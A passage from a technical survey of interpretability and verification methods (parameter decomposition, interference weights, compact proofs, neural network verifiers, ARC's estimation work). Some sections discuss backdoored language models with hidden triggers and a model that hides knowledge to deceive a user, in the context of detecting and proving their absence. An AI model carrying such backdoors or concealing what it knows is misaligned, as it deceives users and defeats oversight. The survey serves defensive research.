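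No such test of parameter decomposition appears to have been published either, although Cao and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Vigouroux and Sharkey on the targeted recovery of mechanisms from weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes other methods that use only the weights, which detect backdoors by looking for statistical differences between clean and backdoored models. Detecting a backdoor this way doesn't show that a decomposition would isolate the mechanism behind it.

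The test would need several kinds of backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that repeat a hostile phrase when a trigger appears. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant it and whether the training examples included written reasoning. A decomposition might likewise isolate a backdoor planted in one way but not one planted in another.

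### Checks to ask for

Anyone judging a claim based on a decomposition can check how well the decomposition works on new text from the same source, and then on different text, such as another language, computer code or unusual formatting. The worst results matter more than the average, because an average over thousands of texts can hide complete failure on a few. The training objective also matters, because a high score when the model runs with only the needed parts means little if the decomposition was trained directly for that score.

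A claim meant to be about the network, such as "removing this mechanism leaves arithmetic intact", should also hold when someone repeats the decomposition with other random seeds and tests the claim using each run's own parts. Repeated runs of VPD match only loosely. When the read and write directions had to match together, the average cosine similarity between the best-matching subcomponents was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Different parts don't prove that a run failed, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

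A test that attacks the masks can use a search that starts afresh and continues until the damage stops growing. Braun and colleagues note that the adversary used during training, which never starts afresh, could get stuck and become useless. They also suggest smaller steps for longer searches, so that the optimiser can tune the masks more precisely. Results for only one number of steps don't show how quickly the decomposition breaks down. At 20 steps, the published decomposition looks moderately robust.

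The size of the remainder needs a worst-case measure as well. In the published decomposition, the average squared entry of the remainder is 0.0000024, which gives a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs a Frobenius norm of about 2.4. If normalisation fixes the length of the input at $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, the longest output the remainder can produce is between about 2.4 and 66, depending on whether its weights are spread evenly over all directions or concentrated in one. The remainder's largest singular value gives the exact limit for each matrix and can be computed without data. Leaving out the remainder barely raised the model's loss on new text, but a dormant mechanism there would not have affected that test.

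## Reading connections between components without running the model

To explain how a network gets from its input to its output, an analyst has to know both what its parts are and which parts affect which others. The weights provide some information about these effects, because each subcomponent reads from one fixed direction and writes to another. But in the networks studied so far, the weights contain far more connections than the networks seem to use, and researchers have needed data to tell which ones matter.

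### A connection as a dot product

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, from which later layers read. Suppose an early subcomponent reads along $V_a$ and writes along $U_a$, and a later one reads along $V_b$. On an input $x$, the early subcomponent adds $(V_a \cdot x)\,U_a$ to the stream, which changes the later subcomponent's reading by

$$(V_a \cdot x)\,(V_b \cdot U_a)$$

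The first factor depends on the input. The second, the connection strength, is the same for every input.

For example, let an early subcomponent read along $V_a = (1,0)$ and write along $U_a = (2,1)$, and let two later subcomponents read along $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-2)$. The connection strengths are 1 and 0. On the input $(3,5)$, the early subcomponent raises the first reading by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Because the second strength is 0, the early subcomponent cannot directly change the second reading on any input. It could still do so indirectly, through a subcomponent in between. If the model normalises the stream, the early subcomponent also affects the length that the model divides by, which rescales every later reading.

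Connection strengths can be compared only after correcting for scale, because doubling $U_a$ and halving $V_a$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged but doubles the strength, $V_b \cdot U_a$. Multiplying the strength by the lengths of $V_a$ and $U_b$ removes this ambiguity.

The connection strength does not measure whether the two subcomponents are ever used together. If one matters only in French text and the other only in computer code, even a strong connection between them may have almost no effect.

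It also leaves out any nonlinearity between the two subcomponents, such as the neurons between an MLP layer's two weight matrices. Suppose a subcomponent of the first matrix adds $(1,1)$ to the inputs of two ReLU neurons, and a subcomponent of the second matrix reads their outputs along $(1,-1)$. The connection strength is 0. But if another subcomponent adds $(0,-5)$, the neurons receive $(1,-4)$ and output $(1,0)$, so the reading is 1. Without the first subcomponent, the reading would be 0.

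In a bilinear layer, the interaction matrix would describe such an interaction exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues have only a rough measure for the MLP layers of the language model they decomposed with VPD. This measure combines how strongly two subcomponents write to the same neurons with how often both are important and strongly active at the same position, so it needs recorded activations. In the first layer, most pairs interacted weakly. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly all the others. The researchers call this investigation very preliminary.

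### Connections that come from overlapping directions

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, many connections are nonzero only because the features' directions overlap. The earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, shows how this happens:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

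Suppose the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. It writes each feature along its direction, reads it back along the same direction and applies a ReLU. The connection strengths between the three features are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task requires only the three 1s. An analyst who read the other six numbers as part of the design would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two.

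These six connections cause errors only when features occur together. If only the first is active, the readings are $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and the ReLU turns them into the correct output, $(1, 0, 0)$. If the first two are active, the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. If all three are active, the readings cancel and the output is zero. A sample in which features occur one at a time would show no error.

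Positive overlaps tend to be worse than negative ones, because a ReLU doesn't remove a false positive reading. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines interference as any nonzero inner product between feature directions, and associates the positive ones with harm. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can also be useful: when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that their readings reinforce each other. We therefore can't tell from the inner product alone whether a connection is noise.

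A list of the strongest connections in a large model could include some that arose by chance, because there are so many pairs of components to compare. Among 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical inner product is about 0.04 in size, but with about 50 million pairs, the largest would be about 0.2.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss two ways to define the unwanted connections, which they call interference weights. One is to compare the actual connections with those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. In the three-feature example, the ideal matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so all six values of −0.5 are interference. The other is to remove one connection at a time and measure the change in the model's loss. Under this definition, the six values have no effect if the features always occur alone, and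 are harmful if they occur together.

Ignoring small connections doesn't reliably remove interference. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that useful and interfering connections overlapped in size. Large models also have too many connections to test each one separately. Ten million features, for example, have $10^{14}$ possible connections.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns a ranking of the connections and removes all but the top ones at once, which accounts for interactions between them. On a toy model from this line of work, it separated interference more cleanly than the methods it was compared with, and keeping only its top connections gave a lower loss than the full model. But the ranking still depends on the model's loss, so the method needs data.

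### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, have since measured interference in a language model trained on ordinary text and computer code. The model in their paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, then calculated the connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. They call these connections virtual weights, and there are about 331 million of them. The model has no normalisation, so each connection is a fixed product of matrices.

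They measure two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a connection of strength $w$ to the score of a single output token, the formula is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation at the start of the connection and $p$ is the model's probability for the output token. The weights determine $w$, while the average comes from about 537 million tokens of text. To take made-up numbers, a connection of strength 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.00001 when $s = 1$. A connection of strength 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, about 6,400 times as much.

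The second property, helpfulness, is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove the connection. A connection with negative helpfulness is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but calculating it for every connection would take a lot of compute even in this model, so they estimated it for samples of connections.

In one example, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" goes to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of strength puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The connection to "utions" doesn't pass through the transcoder, so errors in the transcoder can't explain it.

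The strongest connections are sometimes the useful ones. For example, the strongest connections for a feature that responds to Chinese text raise the scores of tokens that make up Chinese characters.

Another feature shows how several connections together can mislead an analyst. It responds to newlines in certain kinds of computer code. Its strongest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position has little net effect because information about it also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. An analyst who looked only at the strongest positive inputs could wrongly conclude that the feature depends on where a newline occurs. Negative connections from other whitespace tokens matter more, because they keep the feature off when the current token is a space.

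Across the whole model, most connections had little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the weakest connections rather than the least effective ones did much more damage. In a sample ranked by effectiveness, the top connections were all helpful, but further down, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness couldn't separate them.

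Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a model small enough to read, but they estimate that tens of millions of helpful connections remain. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, which is still more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. This estimate does not account for interactions between connections that are removed together.

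What these small helpful connections do is still unclear. Turner and colleagues suspect that the tokens and features they started from are the wrong units, and that the same model would have far fewer important connections if it were described in better units. They also expect similar interference between the parts that VPD finds, but did not test this.

### Queries and keys

Attention provides a more direct test of static readings in VPD. To calculate an attention score, the model turns the vector at the current position into a query and the vector at an earlier position into a key, using two weight matrices, and then takes their dot product. VPD splits both matrices into subcomponents, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of one query and one key subcomponent. Leaving aside the remainders and a constant factor, each pair contributes

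$$(V_Q \cdot x_t)\;\big(U_Q^\top R_\tau\, U_K\big)\;(V_K \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between those positions. The middle factor is a fixed number for each distance and attention head (a unit that computes its own attention pattern within a layer).

Bushnaq and colleagues use the whole product as their data-dependent measure. Their static measure is the middle factor, multiplied by the lengths of $V_Q$ and $V_K$ and given a sign. The weights don't determine this sign, because reversing both vectors of a subcomponent leaves the subcomponent unchanged but flips the sign of the middle factor. They take the sign from each subcomponent's average activation on text where the subcomponent is important, so even the static measure uses some data.

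The model's second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. One pair stands out because, in several heads, its static strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens, including the previous one. The data support this reading, since both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduces attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts has the same effect.

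The two measures agree here largely because both subcomponents are almost always in use. They differ when one subcomponent is only occasionally in use. For example, the same query subcomponent also has a strong static connection at longer distances to a key subcomponent that responds mainly to punctuation, newlines and brackets, and is important on only 16% of tokens. The static strength at a given distance is the same whether the earlier token is a comma or a noun, but the pair adds much more to the score for the comma.

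Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It has strong static connections to two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The query subcomponent is strongly active in both "she is" and "there is", but it is usually important only in the second, because "she" doesn't activate either key subcomponent. The connection to the "it" key also sometimes directs attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the label "finds the subject of the verb" would be wrong on such texts.

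Even the data-dependent measure doesn't determine how much attention a token receives. Softmax depends on the total scores at all positions, so a pair can add a lot to one token's score and still have little effect if another token's score is much higher.

### The fixed part of a transcoder connection

Transcoder circuits use a similar formula. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer as

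$$z_i(x)\;\big(f^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_j\big)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the first feature's activation, $f^{\text{dec}}_i$ is the direction it writes to and $f^{\text{enc}}_j$ is the direction the later feature reads from. After training, the dot product is the same for every input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the same split.

The formula gives a contribution to the later feature's activation only if that feature is on. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders that keep only the $k$ most active features on each input, so its derivation holds only when the later feature is among those $k$. One can't tell from the dot product whether the feature is among them.

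The fixed part also describes the transcoder rather than the layer it replaces, because both directions in the dot product are transcoder weights. For example, a transcoder trained on inputs between 0 and 10 could match the earlier network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ on that range with one feature that computes $y = x$. That feature's connections to later features would be the same for every input, but its output would be too small for inputs above 10.

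Researchers can correct for this difference on any input they run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, adds an error term equal to the layer's true output minus the transcoder's. But this term has to be recalculated for every input, so the fixed connections alone still don't describe the original layer.

VPD's connections are products of parts of the model's weights, so they don't need this kind of correction as long as the analyst includes the remainder. The choice of parts still depends on the training text.

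### From candidate connections to claims

An analyst can therefore use static strengths to list candidate connections for all inputs, but deciding which ones matter has so far required data.

Bushnaq and colleagues trace the connections behind a whole prediction one prompt at a time. They measure the influence of one subcomponent on another by multiplying the first one's activation, its causal importance and the gradient that links the two. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", they traced the prediction "her" along two main paths, one from "princess" and one from "lost". A network reduced to the six subcomponents on these paths gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when an optimiser chose which of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents to switch back on, wholly or partly, the probability fell below 0.0005. A version that held up better under such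 attacks needed 150 subcomponents. The researchers stress that the influence measurements are local to the prompt and don't describe how one subcomponent's activation determines another's.

Static strengths can sometimes rule out an effect without data. In the attention layers of this model, normalisation limits the length of each input vector to $\sqrt{768}$, before any learned scales, so no text can make a pair's contribution to an attention score larger than 768 times its static strength. On random inputs, a typical contribution is about equal to the static strength. The limit is hundreds of times larger, so it can rule out only very weak pairs.

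Filtering connections by their effect on data is more practical, but it can discard connections that matter on unusual inputs, such as inputs containing a backdoor trigger. Discarded connections, including interference, remain in the model and can still affect its output, so a claim about every input has to cover them too. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may matter much less for alignment than the useful connections do, but say that this needs serious scrutiny. They also mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples.

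## Proving a property of the whole network from its decomposition

A list of parts and connections can explain how a network produces an output, but it doesn't prove anything about inputs that nobody has tried. A proof also has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. It takes four steps:

1. State the property and the set of inputs as mathematical conditions.
2. Write the explanation as a computation that is simpler than the network.
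3. Prove a limit on how far the two can differ on any input in the set.
4. Check that the property holds for the simpler computation by a margin large enough to survive that difference.

For example, suppose a classifier should score "stop" above "go" on every image in some set. In the explanation's simplified scores, "stop" leads by at least 0.5 on all of those images. If each real score differs from its simplified version by at most 0.2, the lead can shrink by at most 0.4, so the real network also scores "stop" above "go" on every image in the set. If the scores could differ by as much as 0.3, the proof would fail, even though the property might still be true.

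### A proof about finding the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies all four steps to a small transformer. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, a width of 32 and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all and compare each proof's result with the model's true accuracy.

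The property to prove is that the model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number $b$. The explanation is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the hardest inputs are those with several numbers just below the maximum. By this rule, if the input consists of one 12 and three 11s, the 12 gets only about 53% of the attention.

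The simplest proof runs the model on every input without using the explanation. A shorter proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the model is right on all sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on sequences that mix several others. For the input (7, 3, 20, 15), it is enough to check sequences made from 20, 15 and 7 and from 20, 15 and 3. This reduces the cases from about 64⁴ to about 64³, and the proof also allows for the worst possible order of the numbers.

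Still shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group, or replace a matrix with a simpler one and bound the error. The researchers tried 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of them:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
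| Group the small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with sums bounded more crudely | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with the matrix error bounded more crudely | 2²² | 28.4% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Besides bounding an average, it certifies particular sequences as correct. It leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, although the typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

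#### Why understanding makes the bound tighter

The third and fourth rows differ because of how the proof bounds a sum. Suppose one part of a model contributes $10y$ and another contributes $-10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −0.1 or 0.1. The total is $z$, so its minimum is −0.1. A proof that minimises the two parts separately gets 0 for the first and −10.1 for the second, because it uses $y = 0$ in one and $y = 1$ in the other. If we know that the second part depends mainly on $y$, we can first move its average over $z$, which is $-10y$, into the first part. The two minimums are then 0 and −0.1, so the bound is exact.

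Gross and colleagues used this trick wherever their explanation implied that a component barely varies in some respect. Among proofs of similar length that approximate the attention matrix as rank one, they found tighter bounds for models whose actual matrix was closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability work, therefore treats compact proofs as a test for explanations from any other method. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

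#### Leftover weights with no known structure

The proof has to assume that anything the explanation doesn't cover takes the most harmful values possible. VPD's adversarial masks follow the same idea, but an optimiser tries only some of the combinations that a proof has to cover.

Worst-case error bounds became a problem when Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further. The model's attention matrix is a product of several weight matrices. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so a rank-one matrix approximates it well. They could save work by approximating each of the original matrices separately instead of multiplying them out. Each approximation has a small error, but a bound that assumes the errors combine in the worst way is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

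In the real model, the errors mostly don't reinforce each other. The researchers found no way to prove this without doing the multiplication they had hoped to avoid. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

### Later compact proofs

Gross and a partly new group of colleagues soon extended the method to other small models. As *Interactions between crosscoder features* recounts, Yip and colleagues (2024) applied it to a transformer trained on modular addition, and Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks that learn more general group operations. Both groups obtained informative bounds. Wu and colleagues also showed that a more detailed explanation could tighten the bound without lengthening the proof.

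In all these cases, someone had to write the proof by hand for a particular task. The crosscoder work offers a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, which would remove the manual step, but the resulting bound for a complete model is too loose to be informative. The recipe also doesn't fully handle attention, and it doesn't yet handle normalisation at all. No one appears to have published a compact proof for a bilinear model.

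Another approach is to simplify the model without changing its function. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for doing this by restructuring the model into simpler parts. The third step would then be trivial, because there would be no difference to bound. But the explanation would still include the parts that contribute little, so it might be too long to use.

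### How errors grow from layer to layer

The recipe for crosscoders bounds the error one layer at a time. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible difference between the real activations after layer $l$ and the explanation's version of them. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $\delta_l$ is the new error from simplifying layer $l$, and $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input.

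Suppose each of 12 layers adds at most 0.1 and can magnify earlier errors threefold. The bound after the last layer is

$$0.1\,(1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{11}) = \frac{0.1\,(3^{12}-1)}{2} \approx 26{,}600$$

A threefold magnification is plausible for a transformer layer. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the error already in the stream carries over in full. If the layer's output can change by up to twice as much as its input, the total error can grow to three times its original size.

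Small changes to the assumptions have very different effects on the result:

| Change | Bound after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| None | 26,572 |
| Halve the new error in every layer | 13,286 |
| Explain the first layer exactly | 8,857 |
| Limit magnification to twofold | 410 |
| Prevent magnification altogether | 1.2 |

Two thirds of the original bound comes from the first layer, because every later layer can magnify that layer's error. Explaining early layers accurately and proving tighter limits on magnification therefore help most.

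Analysing several layers together can tighten the bound on error magnification. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 3 and divides its second by 3, and the next layer does the opposite. Each can magnify an error threefold, so the layer-by-layer bound for the pair is ninefold, but together they leave every error unchanged. Multiplying the two matrices shows this but makes the proof longer. In a nonlinear network, the analyst can also restrict the set of inputs, since a layer may magnify errors less on that set than elsewhere. A developer can instead train the network so that its layers magnify errors less.

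Normalisation can magnify errors further, because it stretches short vectors to a fixed length and stretches any error in them by the same factor. A proof therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on the length of the vectors that enter this step.

### Verifiers that need no explanation

Formal verifiers are programs that try to prove a stated property directly from a network's weights. Most build on two techniques, bound propagation and branch and bound.

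Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. In the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest version gives an upper bound of 2 for $y$. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active at the same time.

A better version tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these two upper bounds, $x$ cancels and the total is exactly 1.

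If the bound is still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into pieces, much as Abad Rocamora and colleagues split a box of inputs. Here, the verifier could treat negative and positive $x$ separately. One neuron is off in each half, so even the simple ranges give a maximum of 1. In a large network, the verifier may run out of time before checking all the pieces.

An annual competition gives an idea of the networks that verifier developers now attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe benchmarks that include the following:

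| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| A large image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition, whether or not any tool solved them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify if the property concerns only tiny changes to one image, or if only a few inputs can vary. Gross and colleagues note that most work on verification proves such local properties, while their own proofs cover all inputs to the toy task.

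A proof can also fail because of rounding, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers but networks run in finite precision. Near a decision boundary, the same network can give different answers depending on the software and the order of operations. The 2026 competition therefore specified the software for checking counterexamples. It also awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

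### Checking an explanation with a verifier

A verifier can supply the third step for an explanation of a single layer, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) showed for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a transcoder, they built a combined network that runs the real MLP layer and the transcoder side by side and subtracts one output from the other. They then searched for the smallest limit $\delta$ for which a verifier could prove that no entry of the difference exceeds $\delta$. Attacks on the same network gave a lower bound on the true worst case.

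The inputs are variations on a sentence, such as versions with words replaced by synonyms. For the language model GPT-2, the proven gap for the sparse autoencoder in layer 1 was below 1. The proven gaps were larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders. Attacks also produced larger gaps in later layers, so the increase doesn't come only from loose bounds.

Retraining the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors reduced the proven gap by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 most active features on the original sentence provably stayed among the most active on all the variations. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

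These proofs don't yet connect into a proof about the whole model. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff used as the input set the smallest convex region containing the activations from sampled variations. The guarantee covers the whole region, but unsampled variations could produce activations outside it. Connecting the layers requires each block's proven outputs to fit inside the next block's input set. At layer 6, the input set was about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bound there and in later layers.

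*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits that come with provable guarantees, which Ladner and Althoff describe as work on vision models.

### The missing step for VPD

In VPD, the candidate for the simpler computation is the network with only the needed subcomponents switched on. But its reconstruction error is an average measured on sampled text, so the third step is missing. That average can't serve as a bound either, because searching over masks finds far larger errors.

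A proof must first specify which subcomponents count as needed. If the causal importance function chooses them separately for each input, the proof must also cover that function, which has about eight times as many parameters as the model. It would be easier to fix one set of subcomponents for a class of inputs, such as all sentences that follow a template. The explanation would then be an ordinary network with simpler weight matrices.

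For each matrix, the analyst could next add up everything omitted, including the remainder, and find the largest singular value of the sum. The new error is at most this value multiplied by the greatest possible length of the input. If the singular value is 0.5 and normalisation limits the input's length to about 28, the error is at most about 14. Later layers can magnify this error, so the final bound would probably be useless unless the omitted weights were very small.

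Ladner and Althoff's method might do better, because a verifier could compare the original layer with the simplified one directly. The MLP layers in the published VPD model take 768 inputs, the same number as those in the GPT-2 model they verified, but no one appears to have tried the method on the VPD model. Each successful proof would cover only one layer, and the proofs would still have to be combined to cover the whole model.

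### Bilinear networks across depth

In a bilinear network, the second step can be exact because the weights define a polynomial that equals the whole network. For one layer and one output direction, eigenvalues give the exact worst case. With more layers, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so a practical proof needs bounds that are easier to compute.

Simplifying each layer and tracking the error brings back the problem of accumulation, with an extra complication. A bilinear layer multiplies its inputs together, so it also multiplies errors together. Take a network whose layers never turn an input of length 1 or less into a longer output. If the input to a layer contains an error of length $\varepsilon$, the error in its output can be as large as

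$$2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

With a further 0.01 from simplifying each layer, the bound grows as follows:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.157 | 0.349 | 0.831 |

After six layers, the possible error is almost as long as the longest possible output, so the proof barely constrains the output. The calculation also requires a limit on the length of the activations, because a bilinear layer magnifies errors more when its inputs are longer.

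The 2022 verifier for polynomial networks by Abad Rocamora and colleagues does not simplify the network, but it has a similar difficulty. It needs a bound on how sharply the difference between two class scores can curve downwards. For one bilinear layer, the curvature is the same everywhere and can be computed from the eigenvalues. In a deeper network it varies with the input, so the verifier bounds the second derivatives layer by layer. This calculation adds absolute values, so terms of opposite sign no longer cancel and the bound can become loose.

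Alexandr and colleagues later studied the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary in such networks. General-purpose verifiers may also help, since some support many kinds of nonlinearity. However, the overview of benchmarks for the 2026 competition lists no bilinear or polynomial networks, so it provides no evidence of how well verifiers would handle them.

### Properties that nobody can write down

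The later steps depend on the first, which is to write the property as a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs. This takes one line for "outputs the largest of the four numbers", but no one has done it for "never deceives".

It may not be possible to write "the model does not deceive the user" as a condition on inputs and outputs. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is safe, and a model answers "yes" although the bridge is about to collapse. The model might be mistaken, or it might represent the danger internally and conceal it. The input and output are the same in both cases, so no condition on them alone can separate deception from error. Whether the answer is false also depends on the state of the bridge, which is not part of the input.

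A developer could replace the property with a formal one, such as the condition that a second network, trained to recognise deceptive text, never gives the model's answer a high score. In principle, someone could prove this, but the model might still produce deceptive answers that the second network fails to recognise.

A condition on the model's internals, such as "the deception component is never active", could distinguish the two models in the bridge example, but only if the component is labelled correctly and no other component does the same job. Ladner and Althoff similarly point out that sparse autoencoders and transcoders can match a layer closely and still have no feature for some unsafe behaviour. The model could then deceive even if we had correctly proved that the labelled component stays off.

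### Narrower properties worth proving

Many useful properties are easier to state than those involving deception. The backdoored model in Khilar's example follows a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt starts with a certain four-token phrase. One could try to prove that, for each question on a fixed list, no prefix of up to four tokens changes the model's answer. There are far too many prefixes to test, but the condition is exact and doesn't require a definition of deception.

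Properties that compare two models are also easy to state. For example, a developer who edits a model to change how it completes emoticons might want to prove that the probabilities for all other text in a given set change by at most 1%. Verification tools are beginning to support these comparisons. The latest version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one.

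Such proofs protect only against the failures that someone thought to specify. A proof about four-token prefixes doesn't rule out a five-token trigger, or a trigger at the end of the question. But it would rule out all attacks of the kind it covers, including those that use phrases an auditor is unlikely to guess. A proof about one small mechanism can also be useful before anyone can prove something about the whole model, because it tests whether the explanation of that mechanism accounts for everything that matters.

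### Estimating behaviour without a proof

Gross and colleagues also suggest handling leftover weights with no known structure by giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, has made this its main line of research.

The aim is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. This matters most for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. If each holds on about one input in a million, all three hold on about one in 10¹⁸, so sampling would need about that many inputs to find one case. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply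 them together.

ARC's method passes an approximate probability distribution through a neural network's layers instead of particular inputs. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons each receive a standard normal input, and the next layer adds up their outputs. Each output has a mean of about 0.4, so the sum has a mean of about 40. The sum's standard deviation is about 5.8 if the neurons are independent, but about 58 if they all receive the same input. To give a good estimate, the method therefore has to track how the neurons vary together, particularly when another nonlinearity follows.

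*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, studies wide, untrained MLPs with random weights. The researchers report estimates that are much more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. They compare this to the "base case" of a proof by induction. The next step is to follow a network through training, which they expect to be much harder because training creates structure that a simple distribution would miss.

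ARC more broadly hopes that a conjecture called the matching sampling principle is true. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. In *ARC progress update*, Eric says that beating sampling is a more concrete goal than ARC's earlier ones and more directly tied to applications. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

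Even a very accurate estimate would be an average-case claim. It could show that a model's small leftover errors almost never add up on ordinary inputs, which would help judge accidental failures. But an attacker may still be able to find an input that makes the errors add up.

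## Model size, cost and performance

Methods that need bilinear layers are useful only if developers are willing to train models with them, which depends on how well those models perform. Parameter decomposition applies to ordinary models, but takes a lot of computing and may stop giving sensible parts in larger networks.

### How well bilinear models perform

Noam Shazeer compared several kinds of gated layer in 2020. According to Pearce and colleagues, he found that language models with bilinear layers did better than those with ReLU layers and almost as well as those with SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use.

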